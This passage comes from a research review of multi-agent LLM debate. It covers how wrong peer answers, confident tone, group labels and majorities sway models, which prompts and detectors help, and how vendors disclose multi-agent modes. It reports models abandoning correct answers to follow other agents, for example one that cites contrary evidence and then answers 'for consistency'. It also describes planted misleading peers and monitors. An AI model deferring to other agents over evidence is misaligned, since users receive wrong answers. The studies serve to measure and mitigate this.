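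Because a full rewrite also changes the reasoning, the researchers tried replacing only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. The remaining reasoning still supported the right answer. On the same two sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer on 21 of 129, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 23 of 131 and Kimi K2.6 on 5 of 132. A wrong conclusion can therefore mislead some receivers even when the reasoning above it contradicts it. On BIRD, the three receivers together switched to the wrong answer on only one of 113 questions.

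A draft with a wrong answer can still be useful. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for MuSiQue, the wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the rest. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared in the draft's reasoning.

### Source labels, timing and second attempts

Attributing a wrong draft to a teammate made little difference to how often it misled GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2. Gong and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA questions that the receiver could solve but the draft got wrong. GPT-4o-mini got 17 of 64 questions wrong when the prompt called the source a teammate, 16 when the prompt called it an unverified tool, and 18 when the prompt named no source. With the draft hidden, it got one wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 got between 8 and 10 wrong with the three prompts and one with the draft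 hidden. Kimi K2.6 got too few wrong with any of the prompts for a useful comparison.

Receivers still abandoned correct answers after seeing the draft, even when they had first answered from the evidence alone, so timing did not explain the effect either. An independent first answer, which every debate includes, therefore offers little protection.

The last control tested whether a second attempt alone could explain the results. Both conditions used the same two-step review, but one replaced the draft with a placeholder. On HotpotQA questions with a wrong draft, three receivers answered correctly only with the draft hidden in 47 cases and only with it shown in five. Reviewing an answer again would not by itself produce such a lopsided result.

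These controls strongly suggest that the content of the message caused the errors. The setting favoured the receivers because they always had enough evidence to find the answer. A model solving a competition problem can check a derivation, but it has no passage of evidence to check against.

### Unanimous and divided peers

In a debate, a model usually reads more than one peer's answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then read bare answers from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again.

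In the baseline, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. On average, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, and beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six agreed on the right one. The rates varied widely between models, as this table shows in percent.

| Model | Harmful: mixed → all wrong | Beneficial: mixed → all right |
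|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B hardly changed its answers in either case. With Mistral-7B, correct peers increased beneficial revision more than incorrect peers increased harmful revision, which is the reverse of the pattern in the title.

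Qu and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the overall gap. The peer messages contained no arguments, and a bare answer may lead a model to change its own without helping it solve the problem. The two rates also come from different questions, and those the model first got wrong are probably harder.

The baseline also skews the comparison, because in the mixed group the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one. Moving to six right peers therefore changes the balance of votes much less than moving to six wrong ones. The final levels, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ by only 11 points. In unscripted debates, where peers are often divided, beneficial revisions can outnumber harmful ones.

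Peers who all gave the same wrong answer also did harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Of the answers that were already wrong, 56.8% changed to the peers' shared wrong answer, compared with 20.7% that changed to a different wrong answer in the mixed group. This makes errors harder to outvote because more of them agree.

Hao and colleagues varied the number of correct peers in steps of one. They took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly twice and showed it four peer answers with no explanation.

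| Correct peers | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

In the first two conditions, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and the conditions differed only in the fourth peer's answer. Making that peer correct added only 8.4 points. Exchange could improve most on a vote in this situation, because the right answer is present but outnumbered. Without any reasoning to read, GPT-4o largely followed the majority, much as the counting theory of debate assumes.

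An earlier benchmark, BenchForm, tests whether models follow a majority of their peers, including one that has been right before. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used it on 11 models that are now old, each with six planted peers. When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the largest models abandoned between 10.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 39.7% (Gemma 2 27B) of the answers they got right alone. Within the Qwen2 family, the rate was 95.3% for the 7B model and 28.9% for the 72B model. When the peers had been right in five earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer, the average rate for the five largest models rose from 23.5% to 31.3%.

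Weng and colleagues generally found stronger effects with larger majorities. In their clearest example, the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. Llama 3 70B abandoned its own correct answer on 69.9% of questions when all six peers did this, and on 32.6% when only three did. BenchForm counts these errors as conformity, although the model was rejecting its peers' current answer.

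Dissent did not always help. When one of six trusted peers broke ranks, Qwen2-72B's rate of lost answers rose from about 30% to 39.9%.

### The reasoning attached to a wrong answer

Peers in a debate usually explain their answers, so Hao and colleagues also tested how the way a wrong answer is presented affects whether receivers adopt it. One peer gave the same wrong answer in four ways: alone, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text that could accompany any answer, or with a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often each receiver adopted the wrong answer.

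| Peer message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| False argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The false argument was the most persuasive message for all three models. The generic text contained remarks like the answer fitting the overall context of the question. Compared with a plain assertion, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. Length may account for some of these differences, since the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the false argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

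The rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce because the researchers drew the 500 cases from 100 questions on which full peer reasoning had appeared to turn a correct GPT-4o answer into a wrong one. The researchers also told the model in each prompt that its previous answer had been the correct one, which was true in only 253 cases. In many of the others, the model had originally given the same wrong answer as the planted peer.

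A broader test shows how much this selection matters. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, and showed each model responses from four peers, three agreeing on a wrong answer and one giving the right answer. GPT-4o changed its correct answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. The table above is therefore useful for comparing kinds of message on vulnerable questions, but not for estimating how often models switch away from correct answers.

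The tone of a peer's message, as well as its argument, affects whether a model adopts the peer's answer. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) showed two versions of Gemini 2.5 wrong peer answers to medical exam questions. The models adopted the wrong answer in 42% of 100 cases when it was stated confidently and in 14% when it was hedged. This is a problem for schemes such as ReConcile, which pass stated confidence between models.

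The number of peers mattered in this study too. One peer with an arbitrary wrong answer changed none of 20 answers, but two peers that gave the same wrong answer changed 15 of 40.

### Who the peers are said to be

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they belonged to a group, and varied whether seven peers that gave a wrong answer belonged to the same group. The pairs of groups were AI systems and humans, two families of language models, or "Blue" and "Green". Twelve open-weight models answered without written reasoning on nine tasks. The researchers measured how often a model gave up its own answer for the peers' wrong one.

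The average rate was 13.3% with no groups mentioned, 16.7% when the peers shared the model's group, and 7.6% when they did not. The arbitrary colours had the largest effect, with a rate of 4.2% for peers of the other colour. Human peers were an exception among outsiders, since their rate of 11.8% did not differ significantly from the rate with no groups mentioned.

The researchers then added one peer that gave the right answer. This made almost no difference when the peer came from the same group as the wrong majority. When the majority shared the model's group and the correct peer did not, adding that peer raised the rate of adopting the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%.

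These results seem to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that source labels don't matter. But calling a source a "teammate" or a "tool" does not set up rival groups, and their receivers had passages containing the answer. Their test was also too small to rule out shifts of a few points in every model, and the shift from sharing a group was only 3.4 points in the study by Soffer and colleagues.

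Labels claiming expertise or trustworthiness also had an effect. Describing wrong peers as "safety-aligned" raised the rate from 13.3% to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. In Qu and colleagues' mixed group, giving one of the six peers a title such as "research director" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision.

Qu and colleagues also report that models revised towards an answer about 30 points more often when five titled peers backed it than when one did. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the titles, because peers without titles always backed the opposing answer, so going from one titled peer to five also turned their side from a minority into a majority.

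Designers can avoid most of these effects by leaving names, titles and group labels out of the messages. Such labels carry no useful information in an exchange among copies of one model.

### Prompts meant to protect the receiver

The obvious remedy is to have the receiver reason before it answers. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved the rate at which models followed wrong peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Qu and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of step-by-step reasoning and, separately, of a final prompt to reflect on the conversation and revise. The table combines results from prompts with and without titled peers.

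| Prompt | Right answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers repaired by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflect, then revise | 41.2% | 33.4% |

The step-by-step reasoning prompt and the reflection prompt both made models less open to their peers, whether the peers were right or wrong. When a model reasoned step by step to a wrong first answer, it often stuck to the argument it had written. The reflection prompt mostly led models to return to their first answers.

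Step-by-step reasoning may also work better against planted errors than natural ones. When Gong and colleagues injected conflicting answers on HotpotQA, this reasoning reduced the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 lost correct answers from 45% to 9%, and Kimi K2.6's rate from 15% to 1%. When the errors were the drafts' own mistakes, three of four models stayed within two percentage points of their earlier rates and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 improved but still lost about half of the correct answers at risk.

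In nearly all of 60 failures by the two models that reasoned at length, the receiver cited the relevant evidence in its written reasoning but still gave the peer's wrong answer. For example, when asked which of two directors was from the US, DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that one had been born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks" the other. It then gave the teammate's answer "for consistency".

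Warnings had mixed results. On 120 hard medical questions, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that warning a model its peers might be wrong cut the adoption of wrong answers from 64% to 37%. Presenting the discussion as a critical review cut it to 12%. But on HotpotQA, telling GPT-4o-mini that the evidence took precedence over the draft hardly helped. It lost 16 of 64 answers with the instruction and 17 without it.

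A prompt can make a model adopt fewer wrong answers without raising its accuracy. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o not to change its answer merely because others disagreed, and to switch only if it found a concrete reason. They first used the answer key to select cases in which the model was right and at high risk of being misled. In these cases, the instruction raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. They then selected cases by predicting which answers were likely to change, since a working system would not have the answer key. In this second group, harmful revisions fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

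The same prompt can also have opposite effects on different models. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers after trusted peers began giving wrong ones. This lowered the share of correct answers lost from 44.4% to 22.8% for Llama 3 70B, but raised it from 30.5% to 45.0% for Qwen2-72B.

More specific help worked better. Of the warnings Gong and colleagues tried, telling receivers which claim in the draft conflicted with which piece of evidence brought the largest gains. A general warning brought smaller gains, and pointing to a made-up conflict brought none. The researchers already knew where the errors were, so their result shows only what a system could achieve with a good critic.

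### Why removing messages needs an accurate detector

If wrong messages are persuasive, a system could delete them before the receiver reads them. Gong and colleagues found that deleting wrong drafts raised accuracy on BIRD by 10.9 points, but deleting correct ones lowered it by 20.7 points. Deleting every draft lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, even though most drafts were wrong.

A detector therefore has to be right often enough for the gains to exceed the losses. Let p be its precision, the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Let G be the gain from deleting a wrong message and L the loss from deleting a right one. Deletion breaks even when pG = (1 − p)L, so the precision needed is

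p = L/(G + L)

On BIRD, the detector would need to be right about 66% of the time, or 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7). On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions about several texts, deleting wrong drafts gained only 1.7 points and deleting right ones lost 25.4, so the detector would need to be right 94% of the time.

Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector and gave it the draft and the evidence. On BIRD, 56 of the 61 drafts it flagged were wrong, a precision of 92%, and deleting the flagged drafts raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 7 of the 20 flagged drafts were wrong (35%), and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. The samples of 150 and 120 questions are too small to estimate either change precisely, but both changes are in the direction the formula predicts.

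The detector wrongly flagged correct drafts only slightly more often on 2WikiMultihopQA (13 of 104, or 13%) than on BIRD (5 of 58, or 9%). The main difference was that 61% of the BIRD drafts were wrong, compared with 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA drafts. When nearly all messages are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. So as peers become more accurate, it becomes harder to improve answers by deleting flagged messages.

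Having a different model answer the flagged questions without the draft worked better than deletion alone and raised accuracy by 9.3 points on BIRD. But much of this gain came from using more capable models. Across eight replacement models on BIRD, the models' accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much they recovered.

Groups of models do not reliably find the bad source on their own. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each model in a team different evidence about a medical case or a disaster, and planted misleading evidence with one of them. Under ordinary collaboration, teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable member only 14.3% of the time. They often reached the right answer because the question didn't depend on the misleading evidence, which then stayed in their shared notes.

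Wan and colleagues had more success with a procedure that looks for conflicts between members, weighs each disputed claim against the others' evidence, and only then adds facts to the shared notes. With this procedure, the unreliable member was identified about four times as often on average, and the teams' accuracy rose by 17.6% relative to ordinary collaboration. The procedure works only if members hold evidence that can contradict a false claim, which copies of a model given the same mathematics problem do not have.

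Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues propose a detector that needs neither an answer key nor extra evidence. A monitor privately asks the receiver the same question again without the discussion. It flags the group answer if that answer matches the peers' but differs from the private one. On the medical exam questions, 68% of the flagged answers were planted wrong answers that the receiver had adopted. The rest came from tests in which the peers were right, so the peers had apparently corrected those answers. Because the monitor flags both kinds of change, a system that reversed every flagged change would also undo the corrections.

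## Records of how answers change in unscripted exchanges

In an unscripted exchange, the models write their own messages, so the proportion of correct messages depends on their abilities instead of being set by experimenters who plant messages. Researchers record every answer after each round and count how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Ideally, they compare these counts with those from a control in which the models see no peer messages.

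### Following answers from round to round

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) tracks the majority answer of each group. In one example, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

| | Majority right after debate | Majority wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Majority wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

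Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, although the majority answer changed between right and wrong on 11 questions. Across 6,925 debates by 14 models, groups lost a correct majority 253 times. Always keeping the first majority answer would have prevented 251 of these losses but also 804 corrections, so debate was about eight percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers.

The eight-point gain is much better than most studies of debate report, but the exchange between copies may not explain all of it. When three copies give three different answers, the marking program picks the one that comes first alphabetically. In a subset of the records, about 10% of majority answers depended on this rule, so some apparent corrections may only be groups resolving a tie. The gain also includes any improvement the copies would have made by answering again alone.

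Models differ greatly in how often they change an answer when asked again. On questions where copies of a model had disagreed, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers. Without the results from reconsidering alone, it would seem that peers had caused those changes.

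The control also has to use the same model. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares how panels of debating models and a reference model judge whether source texts support given statements. When the panel's label differed from the reference's, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset and 29.6% on another. Changing the reference model turned several of the panels' gains into losses or losses into gains.

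### Debates between stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered a question, then read one another's responses and revised twice. The table gives the accuracy of each group's vote, in percent, before and after the exchange. It covers seven of the ten groups, and each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

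| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
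| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K. Most of the scores have a standard error of about two points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but a loss in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA is hard to explain by chance. Debate also used nine answers per question, compared with three for the vote.

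Much of the accuracy lost by adding weak models came from their votes. On its own, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU. Voting with two Mistral models lowered accuracy to 65.8% before any exchange, and it fell another seven points after debate.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Most answers that started wrong stayed wrong, and harmful revisions outnumbered beneficial ones. In many groups, accuracy fell from round to round. Models that had kept a correct answer through the first exchange were more likely to give it up in the second.

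Models most often changed a correct answer to a wrong one when no other model had agreed with it at the start, and did so less often as more peers agreed. The size of this effect differed between models and tests. On GSM8K, Llama gave up correct answers far more often than GPT-4o-mini or Mistral did. Wynn and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of social influence. But a correct answer that no other model shares is also more likely to be a lucky guess, which the model might have dropped if it had answered again without seeing its peers' answers. The researchers did not include a control for this, and they asked models in the debate for "an updated answer", which may itself encourage changes.

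Telling the models that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff did not noticeably reduce harmful revisions, and in many cases it increased them.

Debate did no better when small models had to judge whether a given solution was correct. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) report that the best debate among different models reached 84.5% accuracy, 3.3 points below its strongest member working alone.

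### Natural debates among copies of GPT-4o

Hao and colleagues included the control that Wynn and colleagues lacked. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered each question. When a question was disputed, each copy answered it again in three separate trials: alone, with its peers' answers only, and with their answers and reasoning. When answering alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers and kept the other 3,277.

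Of those 3,277 stable answers, the copies replaced 960 (29%) with a peer's answer after seeing peers' answers without reasoning, resulting in 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 switches from one wrong answer to another. They replaced a further 487 after seeing peers' reasoning, although they had kept these answers in both other trials. Those changes included 146 corrections and 166 new errors, so peers' reasoning did slightly more harm than good on the answers that were hardest to change.

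On the disputed questions, average accuracy was still 2.3 points higher with peers' answers than after reconsidering alone, and 3.7 points higher with their full reasoning. The published rates imply that only about a third of the 3.7-point gain came from answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone. The rest came from answers it also changed when alone, so peers seem to have helped mainly by influencing answers that were already unstable.

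Reading peers' reasoning did not improve the majority vote over reconsidering alone. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers scored 76.22%. Reconsidering alone corrected 130 majorities and spoiled 75, which raised the score to 77.35%. When the copies read their peers' reasoning instead, the majority was right on 107 questions that it got wrong after reconsidering alone, and wrong on 107 that it had got right, so the score was the same but took 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so any benefit to the vote in this setting was probably small.

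### Debate, self-correction and unrelated reasoning

*The Cost of Consensus* adds another control, in which models read reasoning about different problems. Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised twice. In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence levels, and reasoning (cut to 140 tokens). In self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

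The two tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into GSM8K problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of MMLU questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions, with three runs of each. The table gives the average percent accuracy of the ten final answers, then the accuracy of a vote over them.

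| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 56.1 → 58.8 | 55.1 → 63.2 | 54.0 → 61.0 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 14.4 → 20.7 | 25.3 → 31.3 | 37.3 → 48.3 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 36.9 → 39.3 | 26.2 → 40.3 | 32.2 → 41.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 59.9 → 60.7 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 62.2 → 66.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 59.0 → 62.0 | 61.8 → 65.3 | 63.5 → 65.3 |
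| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 43.8 → 45.0 | 39.8 → 43.7 | 42.4 → 47.7 |

Debate seems to add 33 points to Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer, while self-correction added 35. Voting cannot explain most of the gain from debate, because none of the ten first attempts was right on 60% of the problems. The first prompt limited working to four lines, and a single copy of the model allowed more space scored 43.5%, so much of the gain probably came from having another chance to do the calculation.

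Self-correction beat debate in the vote in all six rows. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and some of the others are less certain than they look because the significance tests count three runs of the same 100 questions as 300 separate results. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, debate trailed by ten answers in 300, which is too few to produce the reported p-value of 0.002.

Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, and almost all of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, the ten copies of Qwen generated about 2,400 tokens per problem in both methods, but they processed 15,812 input tokens in debate and 3,060 in self-correction. Giving each copy the responses of two peers instead of nine cut debate's total from 18,240 tokens to 8,251 and left accuracy about the same.

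The next table shows how often copies changed their answers in debate, and how often at least one of the ten final answers was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Correct answer present, debate | Correct answer present, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
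| Llama, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 48.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 69.3 | 89.3 |

Ministral did badly in debates on GSM-Hard. In 100 of its 300 results, self-correction found the right answer and debate did not, and in 56 of those 100, most of the ten copies had been right before the exchange. Qwen's rates were much better. They give a revision threshold of about 73%, so debate was still raising its average accuracy. Peers also explain little of Qwen's harmful revision, since copies revising alone changed 6.2% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

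*The Cost of Consensus* emphasizes the correct answers that debating groups produced but outvoted. Outvoting them lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 32.3 points, but self-correction lost more accuracy in the vote in five of the six rows. Ten random guesses on a four-option question would include the right letter 94% of the time, so many of the outvoted correct answers may have been lucky guesses. In every row, debate also left fewer questions with any correct answer, which is a clearer sign of damage.

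### Why unrelated reasoning could beat real peers

On GSM-Hard, voting among Qwen's answers was more accurate when Qwen read reasoning about other problems (63.2%) than when it read peers' work on the same problem, as in debate (58.8%). Debate produced the most accurate individual answers of the three schemes, averaging 56.1%, but voting added only 2.7 points. With unrelated reasoning, the individual answers were slightly less accurate, and voting added 8.1 points.

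Voting adds little once the copies of a model agree. After debate, 83.5% of Qwen's copies gave the group's most common answer, compared with 71.4% after reading unrelated reasoning. Unrelated text contains no competing answer to the question, so the copies keep making different mistakes, which voting can still correct.

The unrelated text may also have helped directly, since it consisted of real solutions to similar problems that could serve as worked examples of the arithmetic and the answer format. That would explain why it also beat self-correction, but this advantage was inconsistent. It almost vanished when the copies sampled at a higher temperature (61.0% against 60.7%), and for Ministral on the same test, unrelated reasoning scored 17 points below self-correction. The result is therefore better evidence that Qwen's peers added little to the vote than that irrelevant text is useful.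 The placebo debates in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment support the same conclusion.

*Who Convinced Whom?* measures how agreement grows during debate in three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For two of the models, debate among three copies scored about one point higher than a vote on their first answers. The gain for the third was smaller and uncertain. But debating copies agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than copies that reconsidered alone, so a system that treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would trust more wrong answers after debate. In twelve-round debates, three copies became equivalent to roughly one independent voter.

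The same study tests when a receiver settles on its answer. The researchers interrupted copies that were about to change their answers, right after they had read the messages, and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% already gave the answer they would later settle on, compared with 22.3% of the copies that changed their answers without peers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The reasoning a receiver writes after reading its peers is therefore often not a real check on them. An early decision is not necessarily careless, though, because a sound argument can settle a question at once.

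### Why natural and planted peers seem to disagree

Hao and colleagues report a result that favours exchange. In debates with full reasoning, copies that had been right adopted a wrong peer answer in 32.1% of cases, while copies that had been wrong adopted the correct answer in 40.4% of cases where at least one peer was right. Qu and colleagues found the opposite with planted messages, as six unanimous peers misled models more than they corrected them.

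Grouping the natural debates by how many of the four peers shared the receiver's first answer reconciles the two results. These figures cover only answers that the copies kept when they reconsidered alone.

| Peers sharing the receiver's answer | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected when a peer was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 24.9% | 43.5% |
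| 3 of 4 | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The 32.1% and 40.4% are weighted averages of these rows, with the same weights for both columns. The bottom row has the largest weight, 43.5%, and the top row has only 11.6%. In the top row, no peer shares the receiver's answer, as when planted peers are unanimous, and harm is again more common than correction.

Correct answers rarely lack peer support in natural debates among copies of one model. Only 98 of the 1,466 stable correct answers had no support, while 768 had the support of three peers and were fairly safe. Qu and colleagues created the unsupported case every time, which is useful for studying how a model behaves under pressure but not for estimating how often that pressure arises.

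Both comparisons are slightly uneven. When only the receiver is right, all four peers are wrong, so adopting any of their answers counts as harm. When the receiver is wrong and no peer shares its answer, perhaps only one peer is right, and switching to another wrong answer doesn't count as a correction. This difference explains some of the 20-point gap in the top row.

The eight-point advantage excludes 891 of the 1,811 stable wrong answers because no peer had the correct answer. Across all stable answers, the published rates come to about 445 corrections and 380 losses, so peers corrected answers only a little more often than they damaged them.

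GPT-4o read its peers' reasoning, while the models in the planted experiment had 7 to 9 billion parameters and saw only their peers' answers. In both studies, models mostly moved towards the answer with the most support. An exchange can therefore make individual answers more accurate when correct answers are common, but models rarely adopt a correct answer that only one of them has found.

### Stronger models, open answers and longer messages

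Most of these records come from small or older models, and the few tests of stronger ones gave conflicting results. *The Cost of Consensus* tested Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 58.6% and self-correction scored 63.0%. After the second round of debate, about 96.5% of the copies of the model agreed, and no group changed its answer again.

Debate did better with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0%, self-correction 87.0% and a vote on the first answers 86.0%. On GSM-Hard, debate came last by about a point. Each test had only 100 questions, so debate's lead over self-correction on MMLU-Hard was three questions.

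The thinking model changed 2% to 6% of its answers per round, yet the study reports a "sycophancy" rate above 93% for it. This rate counts every copy that matches the majority, including copies that never changed their answers, so it is a poor measure of how often peers changed a copy's answer.

Li and colleagues offer broader evidence in favour of peer exchange. In eleven tests of reasoning models, they started debate and private revision from the same first answers, and debate ended with more correct answers than private revision. Still, in all eleven tests, some groups lost a correct majority and others corrected a wrong one. Stronger models may be better at keeping correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate in debate, but Sonnet's groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities and Llama's lost 8.5%.

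However, strong models can have few disagreements for an exchange to resolve. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions that Hao and colleagues used, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o.

Multiple-choice questions may also understate the risk. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that unanimous wrong peers made 23 models abandon 22.8% of their correct answers on such questions, but 71.0% when the models had to recall a fact without options. Those peers were planted, and a fact is harder to check than a derivation, so the difference may not hold in mathematics.

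*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) records natural debates on hard mathematics. Four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 over five rounds. Average accuracy after the debate was 29.8%, against 23.1% for a single answer. A vote over the four final answers scored 29.6%, so voting gave no further improvement.

Bao and colleagues then had each copy write separate advice to every other copy before the revisions, supporting or criticizing the recipient's solution. Average accuracy rose to 35.4% and the vote's accuracy to 34.8%. With four copies, the advice adds 12 messages per exchange, so part of this gain may come from the additional computation.

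Message length also matters, because a limit of 140 tokens, as in *The Cost of Consensus*, can cut off a derivation before the step that would have convinced the receiver or shown it an error. A limit on the receiver's own answer can do more damage. When Ministral had 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, reading its peers' messages made it write so much that 82% of its final answers in debate were cut off before they stated a choice. Debate scored 26 points below self-correction at that limit, but only three points below with 1,024 tokens.

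## What developers report about deployed systems

Since mid-2025, AI companies have sold modes that run several reasoning traces or agents on one question and return one answer. These modes use much stronger models than most of the recorded debates did. But the companies disclose little about how the modes work. Most of their published scores show only whether the whole mode does better than an ordinary model.

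### Three designs from 2025

xAI, in *Grok 4* (2025), announced Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 and described it only as "parallel test-time compute", which lets the model consider several hypotheses at once. A sample screen in the announcement shows three agents working for ten minutes, but xAI did not state how many agents normally run. Elon Musk, who heads the company, added at the launch that the agents work independently "and then they compare their work", as Built In reported in *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*.

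Musk's description fits both debate and synthesis from attempts. xAI did not say which of these it uses, what the agents show each other or how they settle on a single answer. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI had not published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, at launch.

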